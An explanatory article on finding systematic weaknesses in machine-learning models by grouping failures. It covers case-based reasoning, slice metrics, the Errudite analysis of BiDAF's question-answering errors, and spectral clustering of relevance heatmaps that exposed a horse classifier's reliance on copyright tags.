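# Grouping similar failures to find systematic weaknesses in machine-learning models

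## From one surprising error to a pattern of errors

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a list of the objects in it. Engineers usually judge a model by its accuracy, the share of test inputs on which its output is right. Accuracy is an average, so it can hide a weakness. For example, a detector that finds 90% of all stop signs may find nearly every sign in clear weather but only 60% of those in snow. Finding such weaknesses is a large part of error analysis, which often begins with a single surprising error.

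Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in a photograph taken by a car's camera on a snowy road. Snow may be the reason, but the sign may also be unusually small in the picture, bent, or half hidden by a branch. It's also possible that nothing about the picture matters much, since a detector that misses one sign in ten will miss some regardless of conditions. The engineer needs to know whether this miss is a chance error or part of a pattern. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) works through a similar example. A company that blames snow may collect more snowy photographs or delay the launch in regions where it snows. If the detector does just as well in snow, the company has misdirected its effort, and trying to fix the supposed problem may even make the detector worse on other groups of images.

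One photograph cannot show whether an error is part of a pattern, so the engineer needs to compare it with others. A failure case is one input on which the model's output was wrong, kept with its context so that someone can compare it with other cases. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a describable property, such as "stop signs in snow". The model has a systematic error when its error rate on a slice is markedly higher than on the data as a whole. A failure hypothesis is a statement in words of where or why the model fails, such as "The detector does badly on stop signs in snow", which new data can confirm or refute.

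### Solving a problem by recalling a similar one

Artificial intelligence researchers developed the theory of case-based reasoning in the 1980s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, define it as solving a new problem by remembering a similar earlier situation and reusing what one learned from it. In their first example, a patient reminds a physician of another he treated two weeks before. If their important symptoms are similar, the physician can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment.

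Aamodt and Plaza divide the process into four steps, and each has a counterpart in debugging:

1. Retrieve: find the stored case or cases most similar to the new one. The engineer looks through earlier failures for ones that resemble the missed stop sign, and finds several signs that the detector missed in fog.
2. Reuse: apply the old solution to the new problem. A colleague had traced the fog failures to a shortage of low-contrast scenes in the training data, so the engineer tries the same diagnosis for snow.
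3. Revise: test the proposed solution and repair it if it fails. She runs the detector on snowy scenes with strong contrast and on dull scenes without snow. If it fails only on the snowy ones, the borrowed diagnosis was wrong and she has to correct it.
4. Retain: store whatever is likely to be useful later. The photograph becomes a regression test, which engineers run again after every change to the model to see whether an old fault has come back.

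The last step covers failed attempts as well as successes. Aamodt and Plaza want a system to record why an attempt failed so that it doesn't repeat the mistake. Their example is a drilling engineer who remembers an error he made during an earlier blow-out.

Most researchers who group model failures do not call their work case-based reasoning, and it differs from the classic theory in one important way. In that theory, a stored case comes with a solution, whereas a log of model failures usually contains wrong outputs without diagnoses. An engineer can still retrieve similar failures from such a log but has no solution to reuse, and instead tries to infer a diagnosis from what many failures have in common. Shared features are weaker evidence than a solved case, so the third step, the test, matters more.

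The meaning of "similar" also matters. Aamodt and Plaza caution that the physician's reminder is useful only if it came from the symptoms and not, say, from the patient's hair colour. They contrast systems that match cases on surface features with systems that match on deeper, meaningful ones. Surface matching needs little background knowledge, which makes it attractive in fields where such knowledge is hard to write down. Deeper matching needs much more, because the system has to explain why two cases match. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, stored the causal explanation of each diagnosis along with the patient's observed features, and it filed cases mainly by the underlying states of the heart for which it had evidence. It could therefore match two patients with different complaints. Likewise, the detector might fail on two stop signs for the same reason even if they look nothing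 alike in the photographs.

Grouping was part of the theory from the beginning. Janet Kolodner built CYRUS at Yale, and Aamodt and Plaza regard it as the first case-based reasoner. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. When a new case shared a feature with a stored one, the program created a common heading for the two. Under that heading it listed the features that all its cases shared and, separately, the features that distinguished them. A slice is much the same as one of these groups, with the shared features as its description.

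### An early example from a thyroid laboratory

GARVAN-ES1, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists), interpreted thyroid tests for a clinical laboratory in the 1980s. Its maintainers developed a practice close to modern regression testing. They added badly classified cases, which they called "cornerstone cases", to a database and used them to refine the rules. After changing the rules, they could run the database through the system again and look for new conflicts.

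In 1988 Paul Compton and R. Jansen developed a general method, ripple-down rules, from the experience of maintaining GARVAN-ES1. Each rule gives a conclusion for certain conditions and can have exceptions. Suppose a rule recommends tennis on sunny, cool days, but the right answer for one such day, which is also windy and humid, is squash. The expert keeps the tennis rule and adds an exception for wind with high humidity. The exception must apply to the misclassified case but to none of the earlier cases that the tennis rule got right. The second requirement matters because a property that seems to explain the errors may also be present in the correctly classified cases, which looking at errors alone would not reveal.

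Compton and Jansen also argued that an expert's explanation is to some extent made up, in that it justifies the conclusion in the context of the case at hand and does not report how the expert reached it. If they are right, an engineer who looks at a missed stop sign and blames snow has an explanation that fits that case, but she won't know whether it applies to others until she tests it on them.

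### Finding neighbours and forming groups

Photographs and sentences don't come with a short list of measurements like the one a laboratory uses to compare patients, so engineers usually get a list of numbers for each input from a neural network. This list is called an embedding, and inputs that a model treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. Real embeddings often contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how retrieval and grouping work, because one can then draw each input as a point on paper.

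Suppose six missed stop signs have these positions: A at (1, 1), B at (1, 2), C at (2, 1), D at (7, 8), E at (8, 7) and F at (8, 8). The detector then misses a seventh sign, at (2, 2). Nearest-neighbour retrieval measures the distance from the new point to every stored one and returns the closest. B and C are each 1 unit away, A is about 1.4 away, and the other three are more than 7 away. An engineer who asks for the two nearest cases gets B and C, and can look at their photographs to see what they share with the new one.

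Clustering divides items into groups by their closeness and, unlike retrieval, doesn't need to start from a failure that somebody has already noticed. In k-means, one of the simplest methods, the user chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It then assigns each point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the average position of its points, repeating these two steps until the assignments stop changing.

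With k = 2, a bad start for the six original points places one centre on A and the other on B. C is nearer to A, while D, E and F are far from both but slightly nearer to B, so the first round produces the groups {A, C} and {B, D, E, F}. The centres move to (1.5, 1) and (6, 6.25). B is now about 1.1 from the first centre and 6.6 from the second, so it joins the first group. The groups become {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, the centres move to about (1.3, 1.3) and (7.7, 7.7), and nothing changes after that.

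K-means puts every point wholly in one group, even a point that lies between two. A Gaussian mixture treats each group as a bell-shaped cloud with its own centre, spread and share of the data, and gives each point a probability of belonging to each cloud. With the two centres where k-means left them, k-means would put a photograph at (4, 4) entirely in the lower group. Two round clouds at those centres, with equal shares of the data and a standard deviation of 2 in both directions, would give it a probability of about 83% for the lower group and 17% for the upper. To fit a mixture, the algorithm alternates between two steps, much as k-means does. It computes these probabilities, then uses them as weights to re-estimate the centres, spreads and shares. The clouds can also be long and thin, which suits groups that vary a lot in one respect and very little in another.

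This arithmetic doesn't show that the groups mean anything. K-means with k = 3 will return three groups from the same six photographs, or from random noise. The coordinates have no names, so a person has to look at the photographs to decide whether the lower group is "snow". The embedding also determines in advance which resemblances count. If it mostly encodes background colour, k-means will group the photographs by background, and the engineer will be relying on an irrelevant resemblance, like the physician who was reminded of a patient by his hair.

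In Aamodt and Plaza's classification, search over embeddings is closest to instance-based reasoning, in which each case is a simple list of feature values and the system has little general knowledge to guide it. They point out that such methods need a relatively large number of instances to make up for the missing knowledge. Modern test sets are often large enough, which helps explain why a "knowledge-poor" technique is so useful here.

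A slice discovery method is an algorithm that proposes slices on which a model does badly, without being told what to look for. In Johnson and colleagues' formal version, the algorithm takes a trained model and a set of labelled inputs that the model did not see in training, and returns k subsets of those inputs. Each subset should correspond to one coherent group, meaning that its members share a single property a person can recognise, and the model's accuracy on that group should be lower than on the whole set. The two algorithms that Johnson and colleagues studied, Domino and PlaneSpot, both cluster images using their embeddings and the model's errors on them.

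### Measuring how bad a slice is

Three numbers describe a candidate slice. The performance gap is the model's accuracy on all the data minus its accuracy on the slice. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall within the slice. The error ratio is the number of wrong outputs in the slice divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 inputs, and a slice of 60 inputs contains 24 of those errors. The model's accuracy is 90% overall and 60% on the slice (36 of 60), so the performance gap is 30 percentage points. Coverage is 24 of 100 errors, or 24%. The error ratio is 24/36, or 0.67, on the slice, compared with 100/900, or 0.11, for the whole dataset.

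The three numbers can rank slices differently, as a few other slices of the same data show:

| Slice | Inputs | Errors | Performance gap | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 24 | 30 points | 24% | 0.67 |
| A broad slice | 300 | 60 | 10 points | 60% | 0.25 |
| A tiny slice | 5 | 2 | 30 points | 2% | 0.67 |
| All the data | 1,000 | 100 | 0 points | 100% | 0.11 |

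The broad slice may be the better one to repair, even though its gap is smaller. Lowering its error rate to the overall 10% would remove 30 errors on this data, compared with 18 for the slice of 60. But engineers can't choose slices by coverage alone, because the slice that contains all the data has perfect coverage and doesn't show where the model is weak.

The tiny slice has the same gap and error ratio as the first, but there is much weaker evidence that it reflects a real weakness. Five inputs drawn at random from this data would include two or more errors about 8% of the time, so we should expect about eight in a hundred arbitrary groups of five to look this bad by chance alone. Sixty random inputs would contain about six errors on average, and the chance of 24 or more, as in the first slice, is far below one in a million.

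Even that calculation is valid only if nobody used the errors to choose the slice. Anyone can get a gap of 30 points by picking 24 wrong outputs and 36 right ones by hand, and a clustering algorithm that takes errors into account does something similar, less obviously. The remedy is held-out data, which played no part in forming the group or the hypothesis. The engineer writes down the property ("stop signs in snow"), collects new inputs that have it, and measures the gap on those.

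Johnson and colleagues count the hypothesis "the model underperforms on this group" as true when the performance gap exceeds a threshold, τ, that the investigator sets beforehand. With τ at 0.2, or 20 points, the slice of 60 would pass and the broad slice would fail, although the broad slice contains more of the errors. They also restrict the comparison to inputs with the same correct label. For example, they compare stop signs in snow with all stop signs, because a comparison with every object in the data might only show that stop signs are hard for the model. Computing the gap exactly requires knowing which photographs show snow, and most collections don't include that information. Checking every photograph of a stop sign by hand is slow, so Johnson and colleagues estimated the gap from a sample of matching images.

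### How data scientists get from instances to tests

Algorithms supply candidate groups, but people still turn them into claims about a model. *What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues) describes how data scientists do this as a form of sensemaking, a term from research on how intelligence analysts build an account out of scattered evidence. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) summarises the resulting framework as four phases: surprise, schemas, hypotheses and assessment. A data scientist looks at individual inputs and outputs until she finds something unexpected. She arranges instances into schemas, or groups that seem to belong together. She then states a hypothesis about the model's behaviour and tests it on further instances. The older theory behind the framework does not require its phases to come in a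 fixed order, and a data scientist can easily end up regrouping the instances after a failed test.

To evaluate the framework, Cabrera and colleagues used it to design AIFinnity, a system for analysing models that work with images and text. They asked ten data scientists to use the system to choose an image-captioning model while thinking aloud. They report that the workflow reflected the participants' own mental processes and that participants discovered and validated diverse behaviours. The second finding is more informative than the first, because it is not very surprising that people using a tool designed around the framework reasoned through its phases. Ten people is also a small group.

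Rastogi and colleagues studied the early phases more closely by watching six researchers look for mistakes in a model that labels text as positive or negative. Each had more than seven years' experience of studying the social effects of algorithms. Some began from a schema they already had. One, for example, remembered research showing that such models do poorly on sentences with negation, and started from that. Another started from instances, asking a text generator for clearly positive and clearly negative sentences, and, after finding no failures, asked for "slightly positive" ones to make the test harder. Both are reasonable ways to start, though the first can find only the kinds of weakness that somebody has already suspected.

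AdaTest++, the tool that came out of this work, sorts an auditor's tests into a tree of topics and shows how many tests the model passed and failed under each. Industry practitioners used it to audit two commercial models and found failures in 26 topics. The pass and fail counts help auditors decide where to look next, but they are poor estimates of a performance gap because an auditor looking for failures writes sentences she expects the model to get wrong.

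AdaTest++ also lets the auditor mark an output "Not Sure", whereas the earlier version allowed only "Pass" and "Fail". Rastogi and colleagues added the option because people refine their idea of the right answer as they see more examples, and because they often disagree about it in tasks that involve social judgement. If the auditor's standard shifts during the audit, some of the failures she logged are not failures by her final standard, and a group of them may reflect the shift rather than a weakness in the model.

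Inputs can be grouped without using embeddings or topics that a person invents. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) follows the same four phases but runs several models on the same inputs and groups the inputs by which predictions match. The analyst forms hypotheses from how these sets overlap, then checks them against the members' attributes. *Zeno* (Cabrera, 2023) is a general framework for visualising and testing a model's behaviour, and is closely related to the older practice of computing accuracy separately for each subgroup. In four case studies, practitioners used Zeno on real models. They reproduced analyses they had done by hand and found systematic failures that those analyses had missed.

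The tool people use affects which hypotheses they form. In *Sensemaking in User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, 60 people without expert training examined an image-captioning model for gender bias, using either a basic interface, one that let them mask parts of an image, or one that let them filter captions by their text. Those who could mask images tested particular visual cues, such as an object in the background, while those who could filter captions noticed broader differences in how the model wrote about men and women. Looking at a model's failures only as clusters in one embedding may similarly limit the hypotheses an engineer forms, so she has good reason to try a second way of grouping them before she settles on a hypothesis to test.

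## Errudite: testing a guess about a question-answering model's mistakes

*Errudite* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced a tool of the same name for testing guesses about why a language-processing model fails. Its main example is BiDAF, a neural network from 2016 that answers questions about a passage of text. The questions come from SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset), a set of more than 100,000 that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The correct answer is always a stretch of words in the paragraph, so the model only has to choose where the answer begins and ends. Other systems had passed the human score on SQuAD by 2018, and BiDAF's results are now out of date, but the way Wu and colleagues tested their guess still works on newer models.

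The exact match score counts an answer as right only if it is identical to an answer a person gave. The F1 score gives partial credit for shared words, from 0 for no words in common to 1 for a complete match.

### Reading a few dozen errors

Papers on question-answering models often contained a short error analysis. The researchers read a sample of wrong answers, labelled each with its apparent cause and reported the percentage for each cause. Wu and colleagues looked at ten papers with such analyses and found samples of 50 to 200 errors, with an average of 85.5. Many of the samples covered less than 5% of the model's errors.

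The paper that introduced BiDAF, *Bidirectional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016), is typical. It divides 50 wrong answers into six categories, including imprecise answer boundaries (50%), a need for external knowledge (4%) and incorrect preprocessing (2%). The 2% is a single error. Even the 50% is a rough estimate, because if 25 of 50 randomly chosen errors fall into a category, that category's share of all errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

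A bigger sample would make the percentages more exact, but the labels would still depend on the reader's impression of each error. Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018) read 100 errors from each model they compared in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*. All their models got one question wrong that asks for one of the largest music schools in Europe, based on a passage that names several universities and schools in Warsaw. Wadhwa and colleagues blame the error on two features of the example. The passage names several institutions of the same type, and the question rewords part of a very long sentence. Either might have been enough to cause the error, and rereading the passage won't show which did.

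Reading only errors can also mislead when the suspected property is common. If most passages name several institutions, most errors will come from such passages, whatever causes the errors.

### Turning the guess into a query

When asked "Who created the 2005 theme for Doctor Who?", BiDAF incorrectly answered John Debney. According to the passage, Debney arranged the theme in 1996, and Murray Gold provided a new arrangement when the series returned in 2005. BiDAF named a person, as the question requires, but the wrong one. An analyst might guess that Debney's name distracted the model, that the model failed to combine information from several sentences, or both.

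Wu and colleagues generalise the first guess into a failure hypothesis: BiDAF is good at recognising what type of answer a question needs, but other items of that type in the passage often mislead it. Four of the ten experts in their user study came up with this idea independently. To test it, the analyst writes a query in Errudite's small query language. The query selects questions that meet four conditions:

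1. The correct answer is a named entity, such as a person, a date or an organisation.
2. The passage contains more words of that type than the correct answer does, so it holds at least one possible distractor.
3. The model's answer is also of that type.
4. The model's answer has an F1 of 0, meaning that it shares no word with the correct one.

Software labels the entity types, so the query can run on all 10,570 questions in SQuAD's validation set without anyone reading them. To write the query, the analyst has to spell out choices that a hand label would leave unstated. For example, Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate "same entity type confusion" with a model that answered "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti" when asked for a luxury division of Toyota. That answer contains the correct one, Lexus, so its F1 is above 0 and the query excludes it.

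Wu and colleagues applied the conditions one after another and measured BiDAF's accuracy at each step:

| Questions selected | Exactly right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 68% |
| The correct answer is a named entity | 80% |
| The passage also holds a possible distractor | 79% |
| The model's answer is also of the right type | 88% |
| The model's answer shares no word with the correct one | 0% (192 questions) |

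The final group contains 192 questions, or 5.7% of BiDAF's errors, which implies about 3,400 errors in all. On their own, these questions can't confirm the guess, because the query selected them for having a distractor and a wrong answer of the right type.

The 79% is more informative because it includes correct answers. Wu and colleagues conclude from it that BiDAF is not particularly worse when there are potential distractors. This comparison is less decisive than it looks because the 80% covers all questions with a named entity as the answer, including those with a distractor. If nine in ten of these questions have a distractor, accuracy on the rest would be about 89%, ten points higher than on those with one. If only half do, the gap is two points.

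An earlier paper, *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset* (Rondeau and Hazen, 2018), did find an effect. It examined six systems, two of them versions of BiDAF, and called a question easy if all six answered it exactly. When the answer was a named entity, the share of easy questions fell as the number of entities of the same type in the passage rose. But the relationship was weak. Given a random pair of questions, one easy and one not, picking the one with fewer competing entities would identify the easy one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So distractors probably do make questions somewhat harder, but much less than one would conclude from the 192 errors alone.

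The rise to 88% is weak evidence about distractors, because an exactly correct answer always has the correct type. The third condition therefore removes only wrong answers, which raises accuracy. BiDAF correctly answers 79 of every 100 questions with a possible distractor. For those 79 to make up 88% of the remaining questions, the condition must remove about 10 of the 21 wrong answers. The other 11 have the correct type, so about half of the errors in this group are at least compatible with the guess.

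### Removing the distractor

A distractor can be present without being the cause of the error. Wu and colleagues therefore tested the guess directly by changing the input. In all 192 passages they replaced the model's wrong answer with the meaningless symbol "#" and ran BiDAF again. If Debney's name had misled the model, it should do better once the name is gone. The results were:

- In 91 cases (47%), BiDAF now gave the correct answer.
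- In 56 cases (29%), it gave a different wrong answer, almost always another entity of the same type.
- In 45 cases (23%), it chose the same place in the passage as before, now with "#" in it.

Wu and colleagues read the 91 cases as evidence that the distractor had caused the error. The 56 also fit the guess, since the model mostly moved from one distractor to another. Something else must have caused the errors in the other 45. Rondeau and Hazen offer a possible explanation. They inferred that the systems they studied behave as if they first identify the acceptable type of answer and then pick the candidate with the most words from the question nearby. Replacing a name with "#" leaves those nearby words in place, and they may still lead the model to that spot.

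The results therefore support a narrower version of the guess. BiDAF usually answers correctly despite distractors, but when it gives a completely wrong answer of the right type, a distractor often seems to be the cause. The 91 corrected answers make up about 2.7% of all its errors, and adding the 56 brings the share to 4.4%, so a team would have had to fix other kinds of errors to improve BiDAF much.

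Even the count of 91 may be too high. Once the wrong answer is removed from the passage, the model can't give it again, and if the passage named only two people, the right one is the only person left. A fairer test would also remove an entity that the model had *not* chosen and count how many answers still improve. Inserting "#" in passages where BiDAF was right would show how much the symbol alone harms the model's answers. Some participants in the user study similarly worried that edits might have unintended side effects.

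### Other explanations that needed a test

The rewriting test also weakened a seemingly obvious explanation. When asked what year the chemist John Mayow died, BiDAF answered "1641-1679" instead of "1679". The 2016 paper attributes this to preprocessing, which treated the whole range as a single word, so BiDAF could not select the second year alone. Wu and colleagues found 26 answers, or 0.8% of all errors, that contained the characters of the correct answer but shared no complete word with it. A rule that put spaces around the dash applied to 13 of them. With the spaces added, BiDAF got 4 right, gave the same range in 5 and chose another wrong answer in 4. Preprocessing alone therefore explained fewer than a third of the cases the rule applied to.

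Two participants in the user study noticed that BiDAF did badly on "why" questions and tested different explanations. One saw that its answers were too long and suspected that the form of the question was the cause. He replaced "Why" with "What is the reason that" in 151 questions. The answer became shorter for 46 of them and longer for 6, and the F1 score improved for 19. The other looked at passages that contained "because" and found that most of BiDAF's answers came straight after that word. When he deleted the word, the answers got worse, so BiDAF had evidently been relying on it. He had only 40 such questions, and he suggested that more labelled examples might raise the model's score.

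Sometimes the data is at fault. Wu and colleagues also applied Errudite to a model that answers questions about pictures, using a dataset with up to ten human answers per question. Questions on which people gave more than five different answers accounted for 29.9% of the model's errors. Wu and colleagues suggest that these errors should probably not count as mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues had found a milder version of the problem in SQuAD, where they judged many "wrong" answers to be correct except for an added or missing word, such as a unit.

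### Asking ten experts to repeat an analysis

Wu and colleagues recruited four graduate students and six researchers or engineers from industry for 90-minute sessions. All ten had built question-answering models. In the first task, they read the error analysis in the BiDAF paper and tried to reproduce two of its categories as queries over the whole validation set.

Participants rated their accuracy in reproducing "imprecise answer boundaries" at 4.8 out of 5 on average, yet their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all BiDAF's errors. Participants could sensibly read the phrase in different ways. One allowed the answer to be off by at most two words at each end, which gave 22.1%, and another required an F1 above 0.7 without an exact match, which gave 13.8%. For the other category, questions that require several sentences, participants rated their accuracy at only 2.8 because they found the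 original description too vague.

The study also included a category Wu and colleagues had written themselves, for errors due to paraphrase. Some participants took "paraphrase" to mean that the question rewords the sentence containing the answer, while others thought it meant that the model's answer rewords the correct one. If experts disagree this much about a label, we can't compare the percentage of errors given that label in one paper with the percentage in another. A query can be just as arbitrary as a label, but another researcher can read it, dispute it and run it on a different model.

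In the second task, participants explored BiDAF freely. Each reported at least one finding, with an average of 2.1. They rated their confidence in the findings at 4.0 and agreed almost unanimously (4.9) that Errudite made findings easier to reach than their existing methods did. Those who had believed the distractor hypothesis rejected or revised it after building groups like the ones in the table. Participants valued the query language (4.8) more than the rewriting rules (3.6). Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to the time it takes to learn the rules.

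These ratings are weak evidence that the tool leads to *correct* findings, because the study had no comparison group working with ordinary tools and nobody checked the participants' conclusions on new data. For instance, one participant grouped mistakes in which the question overlapped heavily with a sentence that did not contain the answer. This group covered about 18% of BiDAF's errors. Without knowing how many questions with such overlap BiDAF answered correctly, we can't tell whether the overlap makes an error more likely. Rondeau and Hazen's results suggest that it does, but their more thorough method took three to four weeks.

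### Later tools that rewrite inputs

Few people would run Errudite today. Wu and colleagues released the code and the preprocessed SQuAD data, but the package requires Python 3.6, which is an old version. Its rewriting rules also work much like search and replace, which limits the changes an analyst can make. *Polyjuice*, a later tool from the same group, uses a language model to write varied and realistic alternatives to a sentence, and the user controls the kind of change and where it occurs.

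Researchers now call this kind of altered input a counterfactual. In question answering, the term usually means a minimal change to the passage or question that makes a different answer correct, according to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024). If the Doctor Who question asked about 1996 instead of 2005, "John Debney" would become the right answer, and a model that gave that answer to both versions would appear to be ignoring the year. Errudite's distractor test instead keeps the correct answer the same and removes a suspected cause of error.

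Later work has extended the approach to longer texts. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) tests automatic essay scorers on altered essays. It uses fixed rules to add errors or disrupt an essay's organisation, and a language model to correct, simplify or complicate the text. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) alters the reasoning in nearly 150 full research papers to test systems that write peer reviews.

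Language models make their own errors when they rewrite passages. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) examines counterfactuals that language models wrote in several languages. When the target language was Arabic or Swahili, the models frequently misread the instructions or wrote in English. If a rewritten passage is in the wrong language, a changed answer doesn't support or refute the suspected cause, so somebody has to check a sample of the rewrites first.

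### Properties nobody thought to query

An analyst has to suspect a property before she can write a query for it, and Errudite's suggestions help only a little. When she selects a word in an example, the tool proposes related queries, each of which defines a group of examples. It scores each group by dividing its error rate by the distance between its share of the data and 50%. If she selects "John" in BiDAF's answer, the top suggestion is all answers that begin with a proper noun. They make up 35.7% of the data and have an error rate of 27.1%, so the score is 27.1/14.3, or about 1.9. BiDAF's overall error rate is about 32%, so the model does better than average on the top-ranked group. The score favours groups that are easy to study and was not designed to find unknown weaknesses.

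*iSEA* (2022) makes the same criticism of Errudite, that its users must form hypotheses about the causes of errors in advance. The iSEA tool automatically searches for groups with many errors and describes each by a rule, which gives users a first set of hypotheses. Users can also test their own ideas. *iSEA* supports the tool's usefulness with two worked scenarios and interviews with experts, and leaves a formal user study to future work.

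Automatic rules still depend on properties that software can compute. For text, these include the words, their parts of speech and the types of entity they name. A photograph has no such list of parts. If a small, unlabelled mark in one corner causes an error, neither a query nor a rule built from existing labels will find it.

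## Horse photographs with a copyright tag: clustering explanations

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. The tag came from an online collection of horse pictures, and about a fifth of the horse photographs in the training and test data carried it. It is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a sound reason for it. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

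The photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. It covers 20 classes of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two models. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises many small patches of an image as a long list of numbers. The other was a deep neural network that had learned from a much larger collection before its makers adapted it to PASCAL VOC. The table gives their average precision, which is 100 if a model ranks every image that contains the object above every image that doesn't:

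| Class | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Aeroplane | 79.1 | 88.1 |
| Bird | 45.9 | 80.8 |
| Dog | 42.3 | 76.2 |
| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 |

The two models have almost the same score on horses. Anyone who used these scores to look for faults in the older model would have started with birds, dogs and sheep.

### Tracing a prediction back to the pixels

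The researchers found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to one prediction. LRP starts from the model's output, say a score of 10 for "horse", and works backwards one layer at a time. It divides each unit's score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit with a score of 10 received contributions of 3 and 1, the first source gets 7.5 and the second gets 2.5. A unit that fed several others gets the sum of its shares from all of them. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores should add up to 10. These scores can be shown as colours to make a heatmap of the image.

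For some horse photographs, the network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest on the copyright tag in the lower left corner. To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector model no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector model found a horse in that picture only after they added the tag.

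Adding the tag to a picture of a car is the stronger test. Cutting something out of a photograph may disturb a model in other ways, as replacing a name with "#" might have disturbed BiDAF, but it's hard to see why adding a tag to a car would make the model predict a horse unless it treated the tag as evidence for one. We can't tell from these single examples how many of the model's correct answers depended on the tag. Across the test images, though, the Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses with a tag than of those without, while the tag made little difference to the network. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later confirmed the effect with a different explanation method, but again on example images.

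### Why a list of errors would not have helped

Errudite's queries and the groups of missed stop signs both start from wrong answers. The model classified most of the tagged horses correctly, so most of them would not appear in a list of its errors. The slice "horses with a tag" would even have looked like a strength, because its accuracy would have been higher than for horses in general.

The list would have included horses that the model missed. Those photographs had no tag, but neither did four fifths of all the horse photographs. It would have been more revealing to see the model label a tagged picture without a horse as a horse. That error was very unlikely in test data from the same sources as the training data, but could easily occur once somebody used the model on other pictures. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) found similar cases in PASCAL VOC and in COCO, another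 image collection, along with some false positives that such features had caused. A spurious feature therefore sometimes shows up among the errors, if the test data happens to include it in pictures without the object.

### Clustering the heatmaps

Nobody can look through the heatmaps of a large dataset one at a time. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups them:

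1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each one to a grid of 20 by 20 squares by adding up the scores within each square. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The number of neighbours is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Divide the graph into groups with spectral clustering.
5. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group to see what they share.

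Spectral clustering uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Suppose there are four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The diagonal of the matrix gives each heatmap's number of links, and the other entries are −1 for a linked pair and 0 for an unlinked one:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

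An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only scales by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1) gives only zeros, so both lists are eigenvectors with eigenvalue 0. The other two eigenvalues are both 2. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of separate groups, and their eigenvectors show which group each heatmap belongs to. A and B each have the values 1 and 0 in the two lists, while C and D have 0 and 1, so k-means can easily separate the two pairs.

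Real groups usually overlap a little. If B and C have a weak link of strength 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, about 0.1, 2 and about 2.1. The large gap between the second and third eigenvalues, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the matrix to compare classes of different sizes.

For the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. The four groups were:

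- images in which the model used the horse and rider;
- upright (portrait) images in which it used the tag;
- wide (landscape) images in which it used the tag;
- images in which it used wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding.

Clustering the photographs themselves produced only one clear group, and so did clustering the network's heatmaps. The tag covers few pixels, so it does little to make two photographs similar, but it can dominate their heatmaps. The tag also produced two groups instead of one, presumably because it falls in a different grid square in upright and wide images. SpRAy compares where the relevant pixels are, so it can split a single cause between groups.

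Heatmaps can help show whether a model relies on the feature that defines a slice. Both models recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector model's heatmaps suggested that it relied on the hurdles. The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and the rider's knees. Photographs with hurdles tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and that pose may be what helped the network. Editing out the hurdles would test more directly whether either model relied on them.

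### The fault that nobody had seen

The horse tag is weak evidence that SpRAy can discover anything, because the researchers already knew about it. A better example is a fault in the neural network that they had missed when inspecting heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps. In one small group, the heatmaps were brightest along the top and bottom edges of the image.

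The network needed square inputs, so its makers had extended each photograph by copying the pixels at its border. For an aeroplane in flight, this often added uniform blue strips above and below. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried five other ways to make the images square: mirroring the edges, cropping, and filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs, with noise lowering it most and sky blue least. In photographs without aeroplanes, sky-blue strips raised the score, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides.

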